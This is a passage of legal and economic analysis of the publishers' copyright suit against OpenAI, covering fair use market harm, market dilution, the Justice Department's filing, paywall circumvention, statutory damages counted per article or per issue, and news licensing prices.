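OpenAI also argues that its opponents are doing well financially. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on pace to reach 15 million by the end of 2027. Its digital advertising revenue was $114 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7 percent from a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5 percent in 2025, and the company declined to name generative AI as a material risk in its annual report for that year. But in August 2026 it took a $54.8 million write-down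 on its health websites as their advertising revenue fell, a decline that PPC Land doesn't attribute to AI.

Growth doesn't rule out harm, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. It also earns money from products that a news summary doesn't replace, such as recipes and Wirecutter's reviews, and strong sales of those could hide weaker demand for news. But the figures make a large loss less likely, and with a record number of subscribers, the Times will have trouble persuading a judge that chatbots have already destroyed its market.

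For training, OpenAI has the better evidence on lost readers. Browse is a closer question because it fetches recent articles.

### The circularity problem with license fees

The publishers also say that they lost the fees OpenAI should have paid to use their articles. The usual objection is that this reasoning is circular, because a copier owes a fee only if the use isn't fair. A judge who counts the unpaid fee as the harm that makes the use unfair has already assumed that the use is unfair. By the same logic, a critic who quotes a paragraph from a novel would harm the novelist by not paying $50 for it, and nobody would win a fair use case.

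Both California judges accepted this objection in June 2025 and refused to count lost fees for training. Sag agrees with them. The Second Circuit took a narrower approach in *Texaco*, counting lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Companies could already buy photocopying licenses through a clearinghouse, so the court could point to an actual market.

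The publishers say that such a market now exists for AI. Other news organizations have sold licenses to AI companies, including OpenAI. In a brief for the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, cites *Texaco* and argues that robust licensing markets exist for AI training. The Copyright Office similarly said in its 2025 report that the fourth factor disfavors unlicensed training if a license is available.

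An existing licensing market weakens the circularity objection but doesn't eliminate it. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a price with their owner. The Second Circuit held that the use was transformative and that licensing the posters to others didn't by itself entitle the owner to charge for such a use. OpenAI can rely on that case if Stein finds that training is transformative, and the publishers can rely on *Texaco* if he doesn't. The publishers are therefore unlikely to defeat the fair use defense with license fees if they lose badly on the first factor.

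They have a better precedent for grounding. TVEyes recorded television news and let paying clients search it and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit called the service somewhat transformative but still ruled against it, largely because TVEyes had deprived Fox of licensing revenue. Like TVEyes, Browse helps people find recent news and gives them some of it. The main difference is that TVEyes showed Fox's actual broadcasts, while Browse is supposed to deliver only facts. OpenAI doesn't cite the case in its main news brief.

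What the existing licenses cover also matters. If an AI company pays a newspaper for a live feed of new articles, the right to display quotations, and a promise not to sue, nobody can tell from the total how much of the payment was for training, if any.

Sag also thinks licensing can't cover everything a model needs. In his commentary on the Justice Department's filing, he accepts that collective licensing can handle millions of rights, as the music licensing group ASCAP does, but says it won't work for billions. The publishers can correctly answer that OpenAI needs only a few contracts to license their 10.8 million works, but a rule that OpenAI must pay the Times for training would also seem to require payment to everyone who has ever written a blog post.

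### A million articles for $6,800

Judge Chhabria proposed the theory of market dilution in *Kadrey*, but Meta won because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of it. He also suggested that news may be more vulnerable to market dilution than other writing, and the publishers quote him on that point, according to PPC Land.

Using OpenAI's published prices, the publishers estimate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or 0.68 cents each. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. The publishers cite Prism News as a company that uses this method, and say it runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. Many of its sites pose as local newsrooms, which makes them closer rivals to the Daily News group's papers than to the Times.

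The estimate shows that writing has become extremely cheap, but it doesn't include the cost of reporting. A model can write 500 words about a city council meeting, but someone has to find out what happened there. The estimate also doesn't show that anyone reads what the model writes. To prove dilution, the publishers would need evidence that readers or advertisers moved from their sites to AI-generated ones. The book study that the authors withdrew in October couldn't have provided that evidence.

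OpenAI argues that dilution doesn't count as harm. Its brief against the authors relies on *Bartz*, in which Judge Alsup compared dilution to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. OpenAI adds that a harm copyright law ignores doesn't start to count just because there is more of it. Chhabria answered that scale does matter, because no schoolchild can flood a market. His economic argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the Second Circuit's focus on whether a copy reveals enough of the original to replace it.

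The publishers also have a problem proving causation. They argue elsewhere that the defendants' experts admit the models didn't need news articles to generalize. If that is true, a model trained without any news might write cheap articles almost as well, and the publishers would face the same competition even if OpenAI had never copied their work. They could point to Brockman's remark that the models are "excellent at news" and argue that training on journalism made the models better at imitating it. They would then have to show how much better, and whether they lost readers as a result.

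### What the Justice Department told the court

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supports OpenAI on training and rejects the market dilution theory. The department filed it on September 1, three days before the summary judgment motions. It argues that a court must judge each use separately. In its view, training can't replace an article because it shows nothing to the public, and anything a chatbot later writes is a different use that may raise its own legal questions.

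The department also calls Chhabria's theory "deeply flawed." As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If training and later writing were a single use, the department argues, Didion would have owed Hemingway damages whenever she published something that competed with his books. The example explains well why influence isn't infringement, but it is less helpful on scale, because Didion didn't sell a billion people the use of her writing ability.

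The rest of the department's argument is that large license fees would harm the public interest by favoring the biggest technology companies and "old mainstream media companies", hampering innovation and leaving American developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. This is legally relevant because, under *Google v. Oracle*, a court may weigh public benefits as part of the fourth factor. But the department counts the benefits of language models as a whole. If OpenAI could have built nearly the same model without the publishers' articles, the benefit of copying them is much smaller.

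Sag broadly supports the filing but thinks the department separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close copies of them. He says it would be artificial to claim that those copies are no evidence of the training's purpose. On this view, OpenAI's regurgitation tests are relevant to training, and they help the company.

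The publishers responded on September 28 that the department filed the statement without seeing the parties' evidence, according to PayAuthors. That is a fair criticism of any conclusion about market harm. The publishers also say that licenses already exist and the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend.

Two of the publishers' other criticisms are weaker. They complain that the department didn't engage with the Copyright Office's report, but in a footnote the department's lawyers call the report's reasoning in support of dilution "threadbare". The lawyers don't address the report's discussion of pirated sources. The publishers also accuse the department of departing from the White House's March 2026 framework, which encourages licensing. But the White House's position in that framework, as the department quotes it, is that training on copyrighted material "does not violate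 copyright laws".

Stein doesn't have to follow the statement. He will probably find it most useful as a clear argument for separating training from output. That separation leaves Browse unprotected, because the department's lawyers defended only training and not fetching articles to answer questions.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's middle position

The Wikimedia Foundation filed its brief on October 29, treating training as likely fair use but fetching and reproducing pages as likely unfair (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). The foundation's business is very different from a newspaper's, since anyone may copy Wikipedia for free if they give credit and share adapted versions under the same open license.

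The foundation therefore has no subscriptions to lose and no reason to want training fees. It is concerned that a chatbot may copy passages into an answer without following those conditions and come between the articles' writers and their readers.

That makes the foundation's view on grounding more persuasive than the same argument from a company seeking payment. The foundation still has an interest in the result because it depends on volunteers who are more likely to contribute if they visit the site. According to *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026), it also opposes an extreme ruling in either direction, which it says could threaten the open web.

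The foundation also argues in its brief that scraping a page shouldn't count as a copyright "use", so a court should look only at what happens to the copy afterward. If Judge Stein agreed, the publishers would lose their claim that OpenAI infringed when it acquired the articles, and a bypassed paywall would matter much less.

On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that favor fair use for training, several of which dispute the theory of market dilution. Rijo notes that OpenAI left out Wikimedia's brief, although the foundation agrees with the company about training. The omission is understandable in a public relations campaign, but the brief may appeal to a judge who wants to protect AI development without letting chatbots republish the news.

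### The price of getting past a paywall

If someone at OpenAI got past a paywall to collect training data, the Times lost a subscription sale at that moment, even if the training that followed was transformative. The circularity objection is weaker against this loss than against a lost training fee, because the Times sold access to its articles long before AI companies wanted them. Sag also treats lawful access as a possible fourth-factor issue.

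Even the U.S. Department of Justice allows for this argument. It writes in a footnote that publishers can sell, and have sold, AI developers access to paywalled and real-time content whether or not training is fair use. If the government is right, a developer may owe nothing for training on an article but still have to pay for access to it.

The Times's lost revenue is likely to be small if OpenAI was the only customer it lost, but it would be much larger if Browse got past the paywall for readers. If 1 percent of the Times's 12 million subscribers had each paid $100 a year and canceled because ChatGPT gave them the articles, the Times would lose 120,000 subscribers and $12 million a year. The percentage and the price are invented, and no published evidence shows that anyone canceled for this reason. Many people who reach a paywall leave without subscribing, so the publishers can't count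 every article a chatbot summarizes as a lost sale.

However, a chatbot can reduce subscriptions without getting past a paywall. On a metered site, someone who used to open twelve articles a month and now gets half of that information from ChatGPT may never reach the free limit. The Times would lose the chance to sell that reader a subscription even if OpenAI had built the answers entirely from search snippets and free websites. To count that loss against fair use, the publishers would have to show that the answers replaced their wording and not just their facts, and proof that OpenAI bypassed a paywall wouldn't help them show that.

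## Damages and publishers' leverage in licensing talks

The Times could win a large sum from OpenAI without proving that it lost any subscribers, because a copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, for which Congress set a range per work. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) demands "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages", but for infringement the newspaper must choose one or the other before final judgment.

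The paywall messages could more easily increase any damages award than defeat the fair use defense. Whether they also raise the price of a news license depends mostly on how Judge Stein rules.

### How evidence affects a settlement

A defendant can estimate the most it should pay to settle by multiplying its chance of losing by the likely award, then adding the legal costs it would save. If, for example, OpenAI puts its chance of losing at 30 percent, the likely award at $1 billion and its remaining legal costs at $20 million, it should be willing to pay up to $320 million. If the publishers agree about the odds and the award and face the same costs, they should accept anything above $280 million, so a settlement is possible. If they instead think they have an even chance of winning, they will want at least $480 million, which is more than OpenAI would pay, and the case continues.

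A license is worth more to an AI company than a settlement alone because the company also gets new articles or the right to keep using old ones. Paywall evidence can raise the price of a license only by making a lawsuit more threatening, since it doesn't make the articles more useful.

Both sides already knew about the messages unsealed in September, because OpenAI's own employees wrote them and the publishers' lawyers had them before quoting them in the brief. Both could therefore already take the messages into account in any settlement talks. The messages were new to publishers outside the case, so any effect of the unsealing is more likely to appear in those publishers' negotiations.

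### The statutory ranges

| What the owner proves | Statutory damages |
|---|---|
| Infringement | $750 to $30,000 per work |
| Willful infringement | Up to $150,000 per work |
| Infringement that the defendant proves was innocent | As little as $200 per work |
| Circumvention (section 1201) | $200 to $2,500 per act |
| Removal of copyright information (section 1202) | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |

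*17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets the ordinary and willful ranges. An infringement award covers everything the defendant did with a work, so a defendant owes no more for training five models on an article than for training one. But a court must award at least the minimum for each separate work, according to the official notes to the statute on govinfo, the government's site for legal documents. If OpenAI infringed a million separate works, Stein couldn't award only $100 million.

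The circumvention range is much lower, as the statute's text on govinfo shows, and the Times hasn't brought that claim. The claim's value would depend on what counts as an act of circumvention. Nobody has shown that all 333,160 Times entries in WebText, the dataset for GPT-2, came from behind a paywall. If they did, and each download was a separate act, damages would range from $67 million to $833 million. If one script defeated the paywall once and then collected everything, OpenAI could argue that it owed at most $2,500.

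The section 1202 claim has the highest minimum damages. At that minimum, one violation for each of the Times's 6,030,928 articles would come to about $15 billion. But the claim is hard to prove, because the publishers must show that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright information and had reason to know that doing so would help or hide infringement. OpenAI cites a ruling by Chhabria that removing this information for a fair use doesn't violate section 1202. On concealment, PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert reviewed 68 alleged cases of regurgitation and concluded that a user would have recognized the source in 63 of them.

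### Why willfulness gives the messages more weight

In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc.*, Wood (2010) applied the Second Circuit's test for willfulness, which requires the copyright owner to prove that the infringer knew its conduct was infringement or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Willfulness therefore depends entirely on the defendant's state of mind, whereas under *NXIVM* a defendant's knowledge of improper access carries only a little weight in a fair use analysis.

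The exchange still doesn't prove willfulness, because a person can know a way past a paywall and sincerely believe that copying the articles is legal. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit rejected the fair use defense of a copy shop that sold packets of course readings. But it threw out the finding of willfulness because fair use law was so unsettled that the shop's belief wasn't unreasonable. OpenAI can make the same argument. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* came years after it built its first datasets, but they show that a judge could agree that training is fair use.

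That defense would be weaker if the bypass was deliberate. Neither California ruling approved bypassing a paywall, and the publishers could argue that a company confident of its rights would have asked for access. They would still need evidence that someone used the hack, and on which articles, because willfulness raises the damages limit for each work separately.

Even without a finding of willfulness, the messages could affect the award. The Second Circuit's factors for setting statutory damages, listed in *Bryant*, include the infringer's state of mind, the expenses it saved, its cooperation in providing evidence of value, and the parties' conduct. A jury that thought OpenAI had dodged subscription fees could award more within the ordinary range. It might also consider the dispute over deleted chat logs, if Stein allowed evidence about it.

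Either side can insist that a jury set the amount of statutory damages, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998). C. Elvin Feltner, who owned television stations, infringed the copyrights on 440 television episodes, and a judge ordered him to pay $20,000 for each, or $8.8 million. Feltner won the right to a jury, which then ordered him to pay $72,000 per episode, almost $32 million.

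The messages could add more to OpenAI's expected loss by increasing the award than by increasing its chance of losing. Suppose one million Times articles qualify for statutory damages and OpenAI has a 30 percent chance of losing. At $750 per article, its expected loss is $225 million. If the messages raise its chance of losing to 33 percent, the expected loss rises to about $248 million. If the chance stays at 30 percent but a jury awards $1,500 per article because of the messages, the expected loss doubles to $450 million. If Stein finds that all the copying was fair use, there will be no infringement award to increase.

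### Six million articles or 35,400 issues

The Times asserts 6,030,928 articles from 1928 through 2024. A daily newspaper publishes about 35,400 issues over that period, so each issue accounts for an average of 170 articles in the suit. Whether Stein counts articles or issues would therefore change the total about 170-fold:

| Award per work | Counting articles | Counting issues |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $4.5 billion | $27 million |
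| $30,000 | $181 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $150,000 | $905 billion | $5.3 billion |

These figures assume that every article qualifies. The top figure is unrealistic even then, because the Constitution doesn't allow an award wildly out of proportion to the offense. Even so, the figure shows why OpenAI can't ignore a small chance of a very large award.

The dispute comes from a sentence in section 504, under which "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work. In *Bryant*, the court applied it to two ten-song albums, *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*, that two defendants had infringed. The songwriters wanted 40 awards, one per song from each defendant. They got four, one per album from each defendant, for a total of $2,400.

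Wood held that the test is whether the copyright owner issued the works separately or as a unit. It made no difference that the songs might have had separate copyrights or that the infringer sold them one at a time. The court also declined to consider whether each song had independent economic value, a test that several other appeals courts use.

OpenAI can compare an issue of the Times to an album, since editors choose the articles and arrange them. A reader in 1955 couldn't buy the baseball report without the rest of the paper. Under *Bryant*, the Times can't defeat that comparison by pointing out that OpenAI's datasets split the paper into articles.

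The publishers have a better precedent in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes*, a 2016 Second Circuit decision that allowed a separate award for each song the record companies sold as a single, even if it also appeared on an album. The jury had to find that the song was available as a single on the date of infringement. The companies could rely on an executive's testimony that nearly all of EMI's catalog was available that way, instead of sales records for each song. *Another Tortured DMCA Online Safe Harbor Ruling*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says the one-award-per-album rule seems "now defunct" because almost every modern song comes out as a digital single.

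The Times's website works in a similar way, with a separate address for each article. A link on Reddit led to one article, not that day's newspaper. If *EMI* applies, what matters for an old article is whether the Times had put it online by itself before OpenAI copied it, so a report from 1955 could count separately. OpenAI can answer that EMI sold its singles individually, while the Times mostly sells subscriptions to everything.

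The publishers could also cite *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), which the Times lost. Freelance writers objected that the newspaper had licensed their articles to electronic databases. The Supreme Court ruled for the writers because the databases presented each article by itself and not as part of an issue. *Tasini* didn't concern damages, but it makes it harder to argue that an online article is merely part of that day's paper.

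Both sides addressed whether damages run per article in their October briefs. The publishers say they do, and OpenAI disputes it, according to PayAuthors. The publishers have the stronger argument for articles that had their own web pages when OpenAI copied them, while OpenAI has the stronger argument for articles that were available only as part of a scanned newspaper.

Stein could compromise by counting articles from before 1981 by issue and later ones individually. The minimum would then be about $1.5 billion, almost all of it from the newer third of the articles.

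### Registration, time limits and proof

Many of the articles may not qualify for statutory damages. Under section 412, the owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. Otherwise the owner can recover only actual damages and the infringer's profits, and can't recover attorney's fees. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes the registration or ownership of millions of articles. The Times has published freelancers, wire stories and guest essays for a century, so its ownership of some articles is open to question.

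The three-year filing deadline could also limit damages if OpenAI can still prove that the Times should have discovered the copying by the December 2020 cutoff. But if the Times sued on time, it can recover damages for older copying too. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the Second Circuit's rule limiting damages to the three years before a suit. OpenAI could therefore still owe damages for the GPT-2 scraping.

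The publishers must also prove that OpenAI copied each work, and their own experts trace only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works to training. At $750 each, those 6.3 million works would bring all the News plaintiffs a combined $4.7 billion or so.

Actual damages could partly replace statutory damages for works registered too late to qualify for them. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit let an eyewear designer seek the fair price of a license after Gap used his glasses in an advertisement without permission. A newspaper could also seek a license fee, but the amount would depend on what companies pay for articles, which is far below the statutory minimum of $750 per work.

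### What Anthropic paid per book

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the most useful comparison because a defendant agreed to pay it. Cleary Gottlieb's *The open questions in US generative AI copyright litigation* estimates it at $3,000 per book, which is four times the ordinary statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement. The amount was much closer to the minimum than the maximum, even though a founder of the company knew the books were pirated.

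Anthropic's payment covers only about 500,000 books, although the company had downloaded more than seven million copies. The class included only authors with valid copyrights in books from certain pirate collections. Duplicates and registration problems could also shrink the newspapers' claims.

At $3,000 per article, the Times's works would come to $18 billion, while at $3,000 per issue they would come to $106 million. Neither is a fair conversion, since an article is much shorter than a book and an issue collects many authors' work. If a typical book has 80,000 words and a typical article has 800, adjusting for length would make an article worth $30 and the whole group $181 million. People negotiating a settlement can make that adjustment, although the statute doesn't.

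Anthropic was also in a worse position than OpenAI is now. Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's fair use defense for the pirated library, so the company was heading to trial almost certain to owe damages. OpenAI hasn't lost a comparable ruling. If $3,000 per book was the price of settling a nearly certain loss, a 30 percent chance of the same loss would justify a settlement of about $900 per book.

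### What AI companies pay for news

AI companies were buying news licenses well before the unsealing. *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) describes how licensing deals with media companies and lawsuits over AI multiplied at the same time. OpenAI says it made agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, the year the Times sued. More than 20 publications followed, including ones owned by News Corp, Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox Media. Axios also has an agreement with OpenAI, and Axios says the deal mostly supports its expansion of local coverage.

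The companies seldom publish their prices. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in May 2024 that News Corp's agreement could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. Dotdash Meredith, the magazine publisher now called People Inc., was reportedly due at least $16 million a year. In May 2025 the Times agreed to license its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon for use in products such as Alexa and for training Amazon's models. The Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year.

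The Times produces about half a million works a year, so Amazon pays $40 to $50 for each new one if none of its fee is for older works. The statutory minimum for damages is at least 15 times that amount per infringed work. A publisher with millions of eligible articles can therefore threaten to sue for far more than it could earn from a license.

The size of that threat depends on whether Stein counts articles or issues. If he counts articles and all of the Times's qualify, the minimum award would equal about 180 years of Amazon's payments at the higher rate. If he counts issues, it would equal about one year, and OpenAI would have little financial reason to fear an ordinary award. His choice could therefore change the Times's bargaining position more than anything published about the paywall.

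None of the reported prices is for training alone. Amazon's also covers displaying summaries and excerpts, and News Corp's includes the technology credits.

### Buttle, Coffey and the price of an index

Coffey's and Buttle's comments to Digiday concern different parts of a settlement calculation. Coffey said Nadella's testimony shows chatbots replacing articles. If Stein agrees, OpenAI and Microsoft are more likely to lose. Buttle, of the licensing coalition Spur, addressed the money, saying the defendants' conduct had given the content a market price.

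He was apparently referring to a Digiday report, which Abu-Fadel summarizes, that Microsoft and OpenAI had priced and exchanged content. On September 8, before the unsealing, Kint (2026) inferred in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* that the heavily redacted fifth stage of copying in the publishers' brief involved dealings in copies between the two companies. The October version of the brief alleges that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of its Bing index.

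If Microsoft charged OpenAI for a collection that included news articles, both companies would find it awkward to argue that nobody pays for such material. The price would come from a sale between two businesses rather than from a newspaper making up a figure for a lawsuit. The sale would also help answer the circularity objection to counting lost license fees.

But the price of an index doesn't show what news is worth, because an index also includes billions of other pages and the work of collecting and organizing them, and Microsoft may have given its partner a discount. The average price per page could also be so low that the publishers might not want to rely on it. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI paid $100 million for an index of 10 billion pages, each page would cost one cent, and the Times's six million articles would be worth about $60,000.

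Microsoft and OpenAI also pay each other for things unrelated to articles. In April 2026 they ended some revenue-sharing payments and made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. These changes don't help determine what a newspaper should charge.

### What has happened since the unsealing

Davies and Guaglione predicted more lawsuits and more leverage for publishers. The summary above their article suggests that the unsealed material "could set a precedent", but only a court's decision can do that. Abu-Fadel more carefully says that publishers could gain leverage, and more of them may sue, if the Times wins, particularly on substitution or paywall circumvention.

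The lawsuit that the Times and three Daily News papers filed against Brave in November isn't good evidence for the prediction. Brave advertises a paywall blocker, so the papers had a reason to sue that didn't depend on OpenAI's messages. They were also already suing OpenAI, and their lawyers knew about the messages before the public did. One more case against OpenAI wouldn't prove much either, since The Media Copilot had already counted more than a dozen involving publishers by September 22.

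In September, OpenAI announced a program with WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers, to give Ukrainian news publishers training, tools and practical support. OpenAI doesn't describe the program as a license for their articles, and this wartime help for newsrooms seems to have little connection to the Times's paywall.

OpenAI's public position toward the Times has not softened. Rijo reports that on October 30, six weeks after the unsealing, OpenAI again accused the newspaper of seeking an "undeserved payday". Companies often talk tough in public while negotiating in private, so this is only weak evidence that the messages did not change its negotiating position.

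None of these events can be traced to the unsealing. The connection would be clearer if a new plaintiff's complaint quoted the paywall exchange, or if a publisher renewed an existing license at a much higher price for the same articles and permitted uses. Even then, the price might have risen because the approaching ruling gave the publisher leverage, or because the AI company wanted the articles more.

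### What could weaken the publishers' position

According to Axios, a fair use win for OpenAI would be a massive blow to publishers' ability to control and charge for their work. PPC Land writes that a ruling for OpenAI on both training and grounding would remove publishers' bargaining position in every negotiation, while a ruling for the publishers would establish a price floor.

Both predictions of disaster are somewhat too broad. A newspaper that lost completely could still charge for a live feed or for articles its server withholds from everyone else. If Judge Stein ruled that training was fair use but Browse was not, publishers of breaking news would keep much of their leverage, while owners of old archives would lose most of theirs. A win for the publishers wouldn't set a minimum price either, because AI companies could use fewer articles, buy from cheaper sources or appeal.

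The Justice Department's support for OpenAI also gives AI companies more reason to wait for Stein's decision instead of settling early.

As Kint argues, OpenAI and Microsoft can afford to pay, since they already spend heavily on data centers, electricity and engineers, but that doesn't make them willing to. The prisoner's dilemma that Kint describes from the publishers' brief explains the problem better. Every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each would prefer that its competitors pay for it. A ruling that bound all of them might solve this problem in a way that embarrassing messages about one company don't.

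Many publishers also can't make a believable threat to sue. A small news site that never registered its articles can't recover statutory damages or legal fees from OpenAI for earlier copying, so a lawsuit could easily cost the site more than it won. The Copyright Claims Board, a federal tribunal for small disputes, limits each case to $30,000, and the defendant can refuse to take part. A small publisher's best chance is to join a class action, as the authors suing Anthropic did, or to license through a group such as Spur.

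Publishers that haven't sued may also be running out of time. The Times's lawsuit made headlines on December 27, 2023, and OpenAI can argue that any publisher should have checked by then whether its own articles had been copied. On that view, a claim over the early datasets would expire by December 27, 2026, so a publisher that decided to sue after reading about the hack would have had little more than three months to use the oldest evidence. Newer copying can support new claims, but if a publisher registered its articles only after OpenAI first copied them, a court may treat the later copies as part of the same infringement and deny statutory damages.

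A new license also need not include payment for past copying. An AI company that has already trained on a newspaper's archive may want only future articles. It can offer to pay for those and leave past copying out of the contract, or ask the newspaper to give up its existing claims in return for the license fee. Anthropic's settlement, by contrast, paid for past copying and gave no permission for future copying.

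Suppose a local paper could earn $200,000 a year from a license but also has a claim for past copying that might be worth $2 million after years in court. If it needs the money now, it may sign away the claim for very little. The paywall messages would improve its position only if it could afford to refuse the first offer and had its own evidence that OpenAI copied its articles.
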